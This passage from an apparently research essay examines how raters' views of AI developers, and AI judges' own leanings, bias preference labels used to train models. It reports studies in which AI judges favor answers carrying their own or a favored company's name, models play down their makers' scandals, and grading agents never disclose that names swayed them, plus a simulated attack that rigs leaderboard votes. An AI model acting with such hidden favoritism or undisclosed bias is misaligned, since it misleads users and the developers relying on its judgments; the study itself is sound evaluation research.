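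The effect of naming the source might not cancel completely when a rater compares two answers from the same model. A rater who has just read that ChatGPT leans left could look for signs of this and reject whichever answer seems further left. In general, a belief about a model can affect the choice between two of its answers if the belief concerns something that differs between them.

### Beliefs about what a model can do

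Evidence for this comes from an experiment that collected preference labels, though about driving rather than text. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's choices depend on how capable they think the system in training is.

They give the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly. If the car makes mistakes, the inland road is better, even if a video shows the car taking the cliff road without trouble. In simplified form, their model of a rater's choice is

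P(A preferred to B) = σ(α[V(A) − V(B)])

where V is how good each clip seems, given how well the rater believes the car can drive, and α is how consistently the rater chooses the better one. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, except that the quality of an option now depends on a belief about the system that produced it.

To test whether people choose this way, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving safely and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with the car driving faster in one clip of each pair and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015).

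The evidence is modest. The team recruited 259 people but analyzed only 138, mostly because of failed attention checks. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The team counted only answers that participants were extremely confident about. The first video could have affected people's confidence, so the groups may have differed in which answers were counted as well as in what they chose.

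Still, this is the only experiment here in which people's beliefs about a system changed their choices between two examples of its behavior. Production raters usually make the same kind of choice, between two answers from one model. A rater who thinks a company ships careless products might similarly prefer its model's more hedged answers, or its refusals, because a confident answer from that model seems risky. A rater who admires the company might choose the confident answer. Neither would be favoring one company over another, so comparing companies' win rates wouldn't reveal the effect.

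If a model really is unreliable, a rater who believes so and prefers caution may be showing good judgment rather than bias. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent moving around a grid with dangerous squares, and it generally did best when the simulated rater's belief about its clumsiness was close to the truth. When half of the agent's moves were random, it scored an average of −7.4 with a rater who knew this and −8.5 with one who assumed it had perfect control. Developers therefore shouldn't try to stop raters from thinking about what the model can do. The harm comes from mistaken beliefs, and a company's reputation could be one source of them.

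Believing that a model is incompetent is also different from disliking its maker. A rater can despise a company and still consider its model the best available. The driving experiment changed only people's opinions of the system's competence, by showing them the system at work.

### Differences people see without any label

People also rate some companies' models as more slanted than others even when the models' names are hidden. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. They removed the models' names and asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers for political slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that across 180,126 evaluations, people saw Google's Gemini models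 as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views.

With no names on the answers, these differences must come mostly from the text. That makes it harder to detect the effect of raters' attitudes toward a developer in ordinary data. Suppose a survey shows that raters who dislike OpenAI also tend to reject its models' answers. Their dislike may have affected their choices, or they may have come to dislike OpenAI after reading many of the answers and finding them slanted. Nisbett and Wilson's students were wrong to think that the instructor's accent had made them dislike him, but a rater who says that slanted answers made them dislike OpenAI could be right.

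The results also suggest that models' answers differ in ways a regular user could learn to recognize. Participants didn't have to name the company, so the study doesn't show how many people can. But a rater who believes that one company's models lean left may guess that a left-leaning answer came from that company, and that guess can bias the label even when no name is shown.

### The missing comparison

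None of these experiments directly tests whether a company's name can change a preference label. A direct test would put the names of different real developers on identical answers and ask people which answer is better. Liu and colleagues come closest, because they kept the model the same and changed only the company. But their companies were fictional, and they measured trust and persuasion.

Their average result could also hide opposing effects, since people who like a company can offset those who dislike it. Liu and colleagues tested for one such effect. They measured how strongly participants felt that their nation deserved more recognition, expecting those who felt it most to resist the Chinese chatbot. These participants were harder to persuade in general, but no more so when the chatbot was Chinese. An experiment with real developers would similarly need to measure beforehand what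 each participant thinks of each company.

A developer's name would probably change most people's choices less than a label saying whether an answer came from a human or an AI. Many people presumably see a bigger difference between a person and a machine than between two companies' chatbots, and some have no opinion of the companies. The exceptions could be raters with a personal reason to care, such as those who lost work in a dispute with Google or who blame ChatGPT for the end of their careers. Their choices can't be reliably predicted from those of ordinary survey participants.

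## Effort, the wish to please and deliberate mislabeling

A rater's opinion of a company can affect a label even without a halo effect, through lower effort, the wish to please or deliberate mislabeling. The evidence on effort is fairly good, though it comes from simpler tasks than comparing answers. The evidence on the other two is much thinner.

### Effort after good and bad treatment

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk to mark cells in medical images. Some were told that they were marking tumor cells to help cancer researchers. Others were asked to mark "objects of interest" and got no explanation. The rest also got no explanation and were told that their work would not be kept.

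| | Helping researchers | No explanation | Work discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labeled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the center | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

People who thought they were helping researchers did more work than people given no explanation, but not clearly better work. People who knew their work would be discarded did about as much as those given no explanation, but less accurately.

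The table gives each worker equal weight. When Chandler and Kapelner gave each image equal weight and controlled for country, telling workers that their labels would be discarded lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. Accuracy therefore probably fell more among people who labeled many images, and they supply most of the labels in a dataset.

Hurt feelings may not explain the drop. Chandler and Kapelner point out that workers have no reason to be careful if they know nobody will check. Among the workers who finished, those whose work was to be discarded didn't rate the task as less meaningful than those who were given no explanation.

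Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2010), in *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?*, found nearly the opposite pattern. They advertised a one-day job cataloguing books at a German university, at a projected €15 an hour. On arrival, some of the 68 workers learned they would get only €10, and others learned they would get €20. Those on €10 entered 21% fewer books than those on €15, and the gap lasted all day. But 90.4% of the €10 group's entries were free of errors, compared with 84.4% for the €15 group, apparently because the lower-paid workers typed more slowly. They still produced fewer correct entries, about 156 each compared with 185.

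The workers paid €20 did no better than those paid €15. They could have done better, since Kube and colleagues report in a later version of the paper that workers with strong financial incentives produced substantially more.

How the workers were paid may explain why quality fell in one experiment and quantity in the other. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a set amount per image, so clicking carelessly was a less costly way to reduce their effort than slowing down. The library workers earned the same however slowly they typed. If raters behave similarly, resentful raters paid by the hour will produce fewer labels, and those paid per task will produce worse ones. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways. Hourly raters with a tight time limit for each task can't slow down much either, and may read less carefully instead.

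### What workers think of the employer

A pay cut hurts people directly, so it doesn't isolate the effect of their opinion of the employer. Chen and Horton, in *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?*, came closer to isolating it by giving different reasons for the same cut. Workers on Mechanical Turk typed three paragraphs at 10 cents each, and most were then offered a fourth. 74% accepted when the offer was 10 cents, compared with 41% when it was 3 cents with no explanation.

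Some workers were told that people get much faster after three paragraphs, a reason they might consider fair. This explanation largely removed the extra refusals. Others were told that the buyer wanted to "get this work done for as little money as possible", and more of them quit. Those who stayed seemed to do worse work, after adjusting for their earlier errors. Since the pay was the same, the difference presumably came from what the workers thought of the buyer. But each group had only 17 to 26 people, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

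*The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* examines something closer still to raters' attitudes toward a developer, because it did not change workers' pay. In this field experiment on an online labor platform, the employer told workers its position on a social or political issue. Workers who disagreed with the position became less motivated, but those who agreed did not become significantly more motivated.

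This asymmetry matters when raters hold opposed views of a company. In the earlier example, half the raters had a = +0.8 and half had a = −0.8, and their effects cancelled when the answers were equally good. Suppose now that the critics' attention drops by half. Admirers still choose the company's answer 69.0% of the time, but critics choose it 40.1% of the time instead of 31.0%, so it wins 54.6% overall. The critics' resentment ends up helping the company. (This assumes that careless raters also respond less to the company's identity. If they respond to it in full, the two groups still cancel.)

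A better image doesn't necessarily help the employer. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports a field experiment with more than 1,500 workers in which 24% more of them shirked their main duties when the employer introduced corporate social responsibility. The proposed explanation is "moral licensing", where people who feel they are doing good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. A developer that advertises its good intentions to raters could in principle get less careful labels.

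Workers also react to how an employer treats their colleagues. *Measuring the Indirect effects of adverse employer behavior on worker productivity* reports a call-center experiment in which the employer laid off some workers between two shifts. Productivity among those who stayed fell by 12%, most likely because they thought the layoffs were unfair. Raters often see colleagues disappear from a project, although they may blame the vendor rather than the AI developer.

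Effort may also depend on what people think of AI in general. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked people in the United States and the Netherlands to judge three slogans for a public health campaign. Those who thought an AI had written the slogans were 3.4 percentage points (13%) less likely to offer one of their own, and the effect was mostly among the Dutch. The study measured willingness to do something extra, not how carefully people judged the slogans. Nikolova and colleagues also mention a study of a different task in which an AI label increased effort. Raters usually know that an AI wrote both answers, so this effect can't explain a difference between developers.

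Careless raters would agree less with their colleagues and rely more on things they can see at a glance, such as length, whichever company's answers they were rating. But disagreement alone is poor evidence of carelessness. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, gave four keen computer science students clear criteria and unlimited time, and still found very low agreement on open-ended questions.

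### How checks reward guessing

The checks that developers and vendors run on raters' work can give raters a reason to try to please the developer. If raters can't tell which questions have gold labels from the developer's staff, they have to treat every question as a test. This does no harm on factual questions, because the best guess at the official answer is the correct answer. But when a question is a matter of taste or values, the best guess is whatever the developer's staff would have chosen.

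Reviewers' scores work in much the same way. Suppose a rater thinks answer A is slightly better, but believes there is a 60% chance that the reviewer will prefer B. Reviewers check 5% of labels, and each disagreement counts against the rater. Over 1,000 comparisons like this, a rater who always chooses A can expect 30 marks against them, and one who always chooses B can expect 20. Choosing B takes no extra work, and too many marks could get the rater removed from the project.

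A rater's guess about what reviewers want can bias the data even if it is wrong. If a rater expects reviewers to prefer cautious answers but the reviewers have no preference, the rater may never find out, because reviewers rarely mark a cautious choice wrong. Raters who swap tips will also pass the belief on, so others will come to share the bias.

Following the written guidelines isn't a demand effect, even when the guidelines favour the developer. But suppose the guidelines ask only for accuracy and balance, and a user asks which AI companies have had serious safety incidents. One answer gives a full account of the developer's own incidents, and the other plays them down. A rater who picks the second because they are sure the client would prefer it has gone beyond the guidelines. The developer may not want that label, and no one could tell from the instructions why the rater gave it.

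The wish to please can also hide raters' real opinions. A critic and an admirer of the company who both need the work may guess that the reviewer wants the same answer, and both choose it. Strict checks could therefore reduce the effect of a grudge while increasing the bias toward whatever raters think the developer wants. After feedback, the ratings of people with opposite views would shift in the same direction and agreement would rise, which would probably appear as an improvement in a quality report.

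These arguments rest on incentives, not on measurements of what raters do, and the participants in the demand-effect experiments described earlier had no job to protect. Chen and Horton explain that a buyer on Mechanical Turk who rejects a piece of work pays nothing for it. They gave 26 workers a fourth paragraph to type for 3 cents, without asking whether they wanted to continue, and all 26 typed it. Among workers who had a choice, about a quarter declined even at the full 10 cents. Perhaps the 26 feared losing the money they had already earned, but Chen and Horton suggest they may simply have seen themselves as employees, whose default is to keep working.

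### Choosing the worse answer on purpose

Some evidence from other jobs suggests that aggrieved workers deliberately do harm. In *Counterproductive Worker Behavior After a Pay Cut*, Coviello, Deserranno and Persico (2020) studied a US sales call center that cut pay by raising its sales targets. Some workers left, and others had abnormally high customer refunds, which cost both the workers and the firm money. The firm believed these workers were selling customers the wrong items on purpose, and Coviello and colleagues present evidence that they were. The firm didn't assign the pay cut at random, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide.

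In an older study by Greenberg, which Chen and Horton summarize, theft rose at both factories that temporarily cut pay by 15%. It rose less at the one where the chief executive spent over an hour explaining the cut and answering questions, but two factories are too few to say much about the explanation's effect. Theft benefits the thief, whereas a rater gains nothing from a false label except satisfaction. The call center is the better parallel, because its workers seem to have accepted a loss to hurt the firm. Neither case involves labeling, so they show only that the motive is realistic.

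Unlike simple dislike, deliberate mislabeling doesn't cancel out when both answers come from the same developer. A rater who wants to damage the model can choose the worse answer every time, regardless of developer, which makes β negative in the formula.

Suppose careful raters choose the better answer 73.1% of the time, and one rater in ten reverses every choice. The better answer then wins 68.5% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.78 between the two answers instead of 1. If those raters had clicked at random instead, the better answer would have won 70.8%. Reversing every choice therefore lowers the win rate exactly twice as much as clicking at random. But it requires reading the answers properly to know which one is worse, so a resentful rater who just wants to do less work won't do it.

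Zhao and colleagues simulated a more targeted attack using 55,000 votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. When 10% of the votes were adversarial and favored a chosen model, each of the three models they tried rose at least four places in a ranking of 64 models. When 10% of the votes were random, as careless voting might produce, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down.

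These results don't carry over easily to paid rating. The imagined attacker was a developer promoting its own model and could recognize that model's answers from its internal word probabilities, whereas a rater has to guess from style. Arena's voters are also unpaid volunteers who lose little if the site discards their votes. When many models have similar scores, a small change in score can change a model's rank, so a change in rank doesn't indicate how much a trained model would change.

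Paid raters have more to lose, and developers can catch the crudest sabotage with test questions. Suppose careful raters get 90% of test questions right, and the developer requires at least 17 out of 20. A rater who reverses every choice has almost no chance of passing, but one who reverses a random tenth of their choices passes about half the time. The same threshold fails 13% of careful raters by chance. If the test has no questions about the company, a rater who mislabels only answers on that subject will do as well as anyone else.

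Raters also have less reason to fear dismissal when a project is about to end, unless they hope to be invited to the next one. Deliberate mislabeling therefore seems most likely in small bursts, after a pay cut or near the end of a contract. In the data, a rater who usually agrees with colleagues would suddenly choose the opposite answer in easy cases. On open-ended questions, deliberate mislabeling would be very hard to tell from an honest difference of taste.

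### Stress and mood

How raters feel while working might also affect their choices, whatever they think of the developer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk proposed this "rater state" hypothesis in July 2026. They expect raters under long strain to favor answers that immediately validate the user, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical advice.

The strain could arise in two ways. Raters may do preference work after labeling violent or abusive material for the same vendor, or the preference task itself may include conversations about suicide and abuse. Psychologists have found that people use their own mood as a clue to how good something is, which gives the idea some support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

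- The longer raters have worked with distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
- Models trained on such labels show the pattern most on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different raters under different conditions differ most on trauma prompts.
- On distress prompts, affected models offer more validation for each piece of practical advice.
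- On borderline safety prompts, such as a user's mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often and formulaic refusals less often.

They measure the balance of validation and advice as (V + 1) / (R + 1), where V is the number of validating sentences and R is the number that redirect the user to advice or resources. An answer with three validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 2.

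Only the prediction about exposure concerns the raters themselves, and testing it requires records that developers and vendors keep private. The other predictions concern finished models, which could show the same pattern for other reasons. For example, a company may deliberately train its chatbot to be especially warm toward people in distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept this and say that attributing the pattern to raters would require rater-level data or a controlled experiment.

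They report no data that confirm the hypothesis, which is plausible but so far untested. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, not preference ranking. Their planned pilot will test whether the measures work on three versions of one public model, but it can't show whether raters' stress had any effect.

Stress and raters' opinions of the developer could both produce a bias that many raters share, but they should behave differently. A rater who doesn't know who the client is can still be exhausted, so hiding the company's name won't reduce bias caused by stress. Stress should also rise over a long session and ease after a break, while a grudge against a company probably lasts until something changes the rater's mind, which news about the company might do overnight.

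The effects on the labels should differ too. A stressed rater would favor comforting answers from any company, mainly in emotional conversations, while a rater with a grudge against one company would react to reminders of it, even in conversations with no emotional content. If both moved to another developer's project with the same workload, the first would probably still be stressed, but the second's grudge would not affect the labels unless the old company's answers appeared there too.

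The effects of raters' anxiety about money and their anger at a developer are hardest to separate when both feelings have the same cause. A developer that abruptly ends a contract leaves raters with both, and either could explain a change in their labels that week.

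## Views of developers in AI models that act as raters

AI models now supply many preference labels, and in some open projects they supply nearly all of them. OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 are two families of language models with public training data. As Parikh (2026) explains in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu 3's preference data. For OLMo 3, an AI judge chose the better answer in half of the pairs. For the other half, the developer paired an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model and counted the large model's answer as better without having either one judged.

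An AI judge has no wages to resent and no job to lose. But it learned from text by people who have opinions about AI companies, and it is itself one company's product. Replacing people with a model therefore doesn't by itself remove a bias for or against a developer. (For a model, "attitude" here means only a tendency in its choices.)

A bias can do more damage in a single AI judge than in human raters. In the earlier example, 60% of raters had a = −0.4, and the company's answer won 44.1% of comparisons with an equally good one. If a single AI judge with the same attitude supplies every label, the company's answer wins 40.1%. An AI judge may also choose more consistently than people do, which means a higher β. With β at 10, the company's answer would win only 1.8% of comparisons with an equally good one, but 99.8% if it were better by 1. The judge would usually reject the company's answer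 unless it was better by more than 0.4. These values are illustrations, like the earlier ones, and the attitude still cancels if both answers come from the same developer.

### Changing the name on an answer

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a short blog post on ten topics. All three models then picked the best post on each topic, with the posts carrying correct names, false names or no names. The table shows the share of each model's votes that went to its own posts.

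| Judge | No names | Correct names | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% as "Gemini" |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 54.2% as "ChatGPT", 18.5% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% as "Claude" |

The posts are the same across each row. Across the whole experiment, false names shifted the votes by up to 50 percentage points, but shifted scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness by at most 12 points. Picking a winner, which is what a preference label records, was therefore more sensitive to the names than scoring was.

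Gemini's row is the most revealing, because Gemini mostly rejected its own posts once it saw its name on them. That looks like a response to reputation rather than loyalty. However, the test covered only ten topics, and the rival posts also had false names, so a post could gain votes just because a competitor now had the "Gemini" label.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, argue that using real model names can't separate a judge's bias toward its own work from the effect of a model's reputation. To remove writing style as well as names, they had ten models repeatedly choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then score one another's selections from 1 to 7. The judges saw each selection described as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of which model made it. Selections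 described as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, and all ten judges showed this bias. When the judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10, the effect on the overall score was only about 0.2 points, and proposals described as the judge's own scored slightly lower for feasibility.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that is closer to commercial grading. The researchers gave AI coding agents files of questions with four answers each and asked them to pick the best answer to each question. A single model had written all the answers, but the files randomly labeled them as the work of two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. An unbiased agent would pick each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, picked answers labeled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labeled GPT-4o in 26%. If choices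 among four answers follow the same rule as choices between two, the gap is about 0.35 on the Bradley-Terry scale, compared with 0.24 in the example of the mildly hostile workforce.

When Betley and colleagues asked directly, Claude rated Opus 3 as better than GPT-4o at proofs, so the proof results alone don't show favoritism. On everyday questions, it rated Opus 3 lower than GPT-4o but still picked answers labeled Opus 3 more often. OpenAI's Codex favored the GPT-4o label on everyday questions but not on proofs. In 500 grading runs per agent, neither agent told the user that the names had affected its choices. Asking an AI judge whether it is biased may therefore be as uninformative as it was with Nisbett and Wilson's students.

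AI raters don't seem to share one ranking of developers. In a small 2026 test, three open-weight models reviewed the same code labeled with different models' names and decided whether to accept it or test it first. OpenAI's gpt-oss was most lenient toward OpenAI names and harshest toward Google's Gemma. Alibaba's Qwen was most lenient toward Anthropic names and least lenient toward those of its own family. Each reviewer's ranking was fairly stable, but the rankings conflicted. The test used only 63 pieces of code, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and translating the instructions into Polish reversed Qwen's general reaction to seeing a name. Qwen's preference for Anthropic may be real, since a Qwen agent also favored the Anthropic labels in Betley and colleagues' test.

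A panel of AI judges that disagree about developers should cancel some of the bias, but not a bias they all share. UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* (2025) describes an experiment by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale at the University of Zurich, in which four companies' models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time about texts with no stated author. When the researchers attributed the same texts to a person from China, all four models agreed with the texts less, including the Chinese model DeepSeek. A majority vote of the four models wouldn't have removed this bias, though it concerned nationality and not companies.

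Other tests found little or no bias. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that, across 25 snippets, coding agents did not grade code higher when it was credited to their own company rather than a rival. Anthropic tests whether Claude rates transcripts more highly when told that Claude wrote them. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card, this bias was below 0.2 points out of 10 for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and larger for the older Haiku 4.5. A bias of 0.2 points has little effect on a score but could decide a close comparison.

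### Telling a model that it is a rival

The most striking results come from changing the name given to the judge rather than the name attached to the answer. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two names after each. Through OpenAI's API, GPT-4o showed no preference between "GPT" and its competitors. Lehr and colleagues suspected that it had no information about which model it was, because the API leaves out the instruction about its identity that ChatGPT normally receives.

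When researchers added a line to GPT-4o's instructions identifying it as ChatGPT, it matched good words with OpenAI and bad words with Google 98% of the time. When the line identified it as Gemini, the figure fell to 10%. The line also worked with Kingo, an invented model from an invented company that GPT-4o could not have read about.

Word matching is very different from judging answers, and the effect was much smaller in more realistic tasks. GPT-4o scored a job applicant who had praised GPT at 5.17 out of 7, and one who had praised Gemini at 4.98. When GPT-4o was told that it was Gemini, it gave the first applicant 5.05 and the second 5.12. The order reversed, but both gaps were under 0.2 points. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the effect.

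When labeling preferences, the same AI judge could favor different responses depending on a sentence in its instructions that has nothing to do with the task. People's views of a company are presumably harder to reverse.

### Style as against reputation

If names were the main cause of self-preference, hiding them should remove most of it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this on real questions from doctors. Eight models each answered every question and then ranked all the answers. The researchers measured self-preference as the difference between the rank a model gave its own answer and the average rank the other seven gave it. For example, if a model ranked its own answer second and the others ranked it fourth on average, the self-preference is 2 places.

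On the same 200 questions and answers, self-preference averaged 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Showing the names therefore slightly reduced the bias, which was already present without them. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to familiar style, formatting or ways of reasoning.

Two other studies suggest that judges favor their own answers partly because they recognize them. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between judges identifying an answer as their own and preferring it, among cases where the preference was harmful. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether judges simply like text they find predictable. Even among the most predictable answers to coding problems, the measure of self-preference was 1.48, where 1 would mean none. For answers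 the judge recognized as its own, it was 1.88. But a model may also write in a style because it rates that style highly, in which case recognizing the answer would not affect the rating.

Chae and colleagues' findings on story ingredients support the importance of style. With no writing to judge and no labels, self-preference disappeared once they accounted for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The models' selections were still distinctive enough for a simple program to identify the right model half the time, against 10% by chance. The judges either didn't detect these patterns or didn't reward them.

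The medical result could also have causes other than style. A model that overestimates how well a treatment works will recommend it when acting as a doctor and approve of it when acting as a judge. Doctors also haven't finished checking the answers, so the judge might be right.

The medical study is also weaker evidence about reputation than it seems, because a reputation that all the judges share cancels out of its measure of self-preference. Suppose that the name "Claude" moves an answer up one place with every judge. An answer that its own model ranked second and the others ranked fourth would move to first and third, and the measured self-preference would still be 2 places. A general dislike of a company cancels out in the same way when a rater compares two of its answers. The results are therefore consistent with those of Saraf and colleagues, where the "Claude" name helped with all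 three judges. Some judges in the medical study may also have failed to recognize their own names, as GPT-4o did, and so been unable to tell which answer was theirs.

Style and names probably both influence AI judges, since judges respond to style when names are hidden and also to names when they are shown. For a developer using an AI judge, the difference matters less than it might appear, because a judge biased against Google and a judge biased against Gemini's writing style would both train a new model to avoid writing like Gemini.

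### How models treat their own makers

Many models also favor their own developer when answering users. Parikh asked 102 models to recommend an AI assistant. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other developers' models named it in 15%. This preference didn't extend to a company's other products. Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

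In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies. They measured how much more favorably each company's models discussed its own scandals, after adjusting for how positive each model was in general and how bad each story was. On a scale where 1 means total loyalty and 0 means none, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear bias. At each of the four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model tested was the least biased, although it may also have been the best at noticing that it was being tested.

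The bias can be hard to spot in a single answer. Betley and colleagues asked models for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making dull jobs more interesting in 50% of its answers when the new job was at Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's models leaned slightly against Google.

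None of these tasks produces a preference label, and a model that recommends its maker's product might still judge answers fairly. The AI judges that scored the discussions for Finke and Casper did not know which model had written them, and they showed no sign of favoring their own companies. The results matter here mainly because biased labels could produce a bias toward a developer in a finished model.

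### Pretraining, instructions or feedback

A model's bias toward a company could come from its pretraining text, its developer's instructions, or the preference labels used to train it.

There is fairly strong evidence that pretraining influences reward models' values in general. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about achievement and independence, while the Gemma-based models favored words about love and friendship. The gap narrowed during training but remained after 77,000 preference pairs. With a different dataset, about 100,000 pairs largely removed it. A reward model can therefore have leanings that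 didn't come from its raters. Christian and colleagues didn't test company names, but people write a lot online about which AI company is best, and a model could learn a ranking from that.

Pretraining can't easily explain why models favor their own makers, since the companies train on much of the same public text. Developers' instructions explain this better. One line about identity was enough to reverse GPT-4o's preferences, and Kingo's company had no reputation for a model to learn in pretraining. Finke and Casper also point to the published rules for Claude, under which it should be "quite cautious" about causing Anthropic legal or reputational harm. The same document says that Claude shouldn't privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users, but a model could overgeneralize from the first rule without anyone intending it. The results for Gemini fit this explanation less well. When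 Lehr and colleagues told a Gemini model that it was Gemini, it favored Google over both OpenAI and Anthropic in word matching. But Finke and Casper found no clear bias toward Google in Gemini models' answers to more realistic questions, and neither did Betley and colleagues. Telling a model who made it may not be enough to make it favor that company in such tasks, or the models may have lacked information about their identity in those tests.

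Parikh has the best evidence on feedback, though it concerns brands in general. OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 are useful here because their developer releases a copy of the model after each stage of training. Parikh gave each copy short lists of brands, including the best-known one and the one that AI models most often recommend, such as Nike and Brooks for running shoes. Learning to imitate good answers changed the choice little. Direct preference optimization, the stage that trains on preference labels, then moved it toward the recommended brand by 24 percentage points in the smaller OLMo 3 model, 16 in the larger one and 11 in Tulu 3. (When the smaller OLMo model answered freely, the shift came one stage later, in reinforcement learning.)

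The preference data hardly mentioned these brands. In 260,000 pairs for OLMo 3, the winning answer named the recommended brand three times. Tulu 3 also moved 8 points toward the brands that GPT-4o, its judge, would recommend. If a judge's preferences can spread this way, searching a dataset for company names wouldn't be enough to rule out a bias about companies.

The experiment shows that training on preferences can change which brands a model recommends. People didn't choose the winning answers in these datasets, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human rater's feelings about a developer would have a similar effect.

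Examining the finished models can't show which of the three causes is responsible, because all three can produce the same behavior. Suppose a model plays down its maker's scandals. Its raters may have admired the company, or guessed that the client would like a gentle answer. The developer may have written a rule about reputation, or trained the model on its own employees' favorable accounts of the company. Isolating the raters' effect would require two models with the same starting point and instructions, trained on labels from people who differed only in their view of the developer. None of these studies includes such a pair.

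Gemini is slightly less favorable to Google than to other companies in Betley and colleagues' tests. In one test, which asked how likely the AI boom was to collapse, Gemini's summarized reasoning sometimes discussed Google's own business risks, such as AI reducing its income from search advertising. Those passages largely account for the difference. Without them, one could easily attribute it to anger among Gemini's raters, some of whom lost their jobs after complaining about pay.

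## How to test a preference dataset for the effect

The strongest test is an experiment that randomly varies what raters are told about the client. A vendor splits its raters at random into three groups. It tells the first group that the work is for developer A, the second that it is for developer B, and the third only that the client prefers to stay anonymous. All three groups get the same pairs of answers, instructions and pay. Because the split is random, the groups should be similar in age, politics and skill. If their labels differ by more than would be expected by chance, the difference comes from what they were told about the client.

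If both answers in a pair come from one model and neither has anything to do with the company, raters' general dislike of the company cancels out, and the experiment may find nothing however strong that dislike is. The set should therefore include pairs in which only one answer (the marked answer) brings the company to mind, such as a refusal that cites company policy next to one that gives no reason. It should also include ordinary pairs, about cooking or spreadsheets. If naming the client changes choices on the ordinary pairs too, raters are probably working less carefully or interpreting "better" differently.

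The vendor can run this test without lying to raters. If developers A and B agree to share the labels, the work is for both of them, and the vendor can tell each group of raters about only one developer until the project ends.

Raters may already suspect who the client is. Suppose 30% of the anonymous group believes it is company A. Naming A then gives new information to only 70% of raters, so the measured effect shrinks by 30% and the experiment needs about twice as many labels to detect it. The vendor should therefore ask all raters which company they think the client was, but only after their last label, so that the question can't influence their work. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also asked about preference and perception separately, in a study of personalized models. Participants saw answers from four models under neutral names such as "Model A", chose the one they preferred,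 and separately chose the one that felt most personalized.

An average of zero wouldn't settle the matter either, since critics and admirers can offset each other. The vendor therefore needs to know what raters thought of the company beforehand. This also helps to tell the possible routes apart:

| Route | Critics, once they know the client | Admirers, once they know the client |
|---|---|---|
| Halo effect | Choose the marked answer less often | Choose the marked answer more often |
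| Wish to please | Move toward what they think the client wants | Move the same way |
| Lower effort | Make more mistakes on all subjects | Change little |
| Deliberate mislabeling | Choose the worse answer even in easy pairs | Change little |

Randomly choosing which raters are told the developer's name doesn't randomize their existing opinions of the developer. If the name affects critics' ratings but not admirers', some other difference between the two groups could be the reason.

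### Swapping names and swapping vendors

A second experiment puts company names on the answers themselves. Some raters see a pair with "OpenAI" above the first answer and "Google" above the second, and others see the same pair with the names reversed. Suppose the first answer wins 55% of the time under one name and 49% under the other. The log-odds are 0.20 and −0.04, and half the difference, 0.12, is the advantage of the better-liked name on the Bradley-Terry scale.

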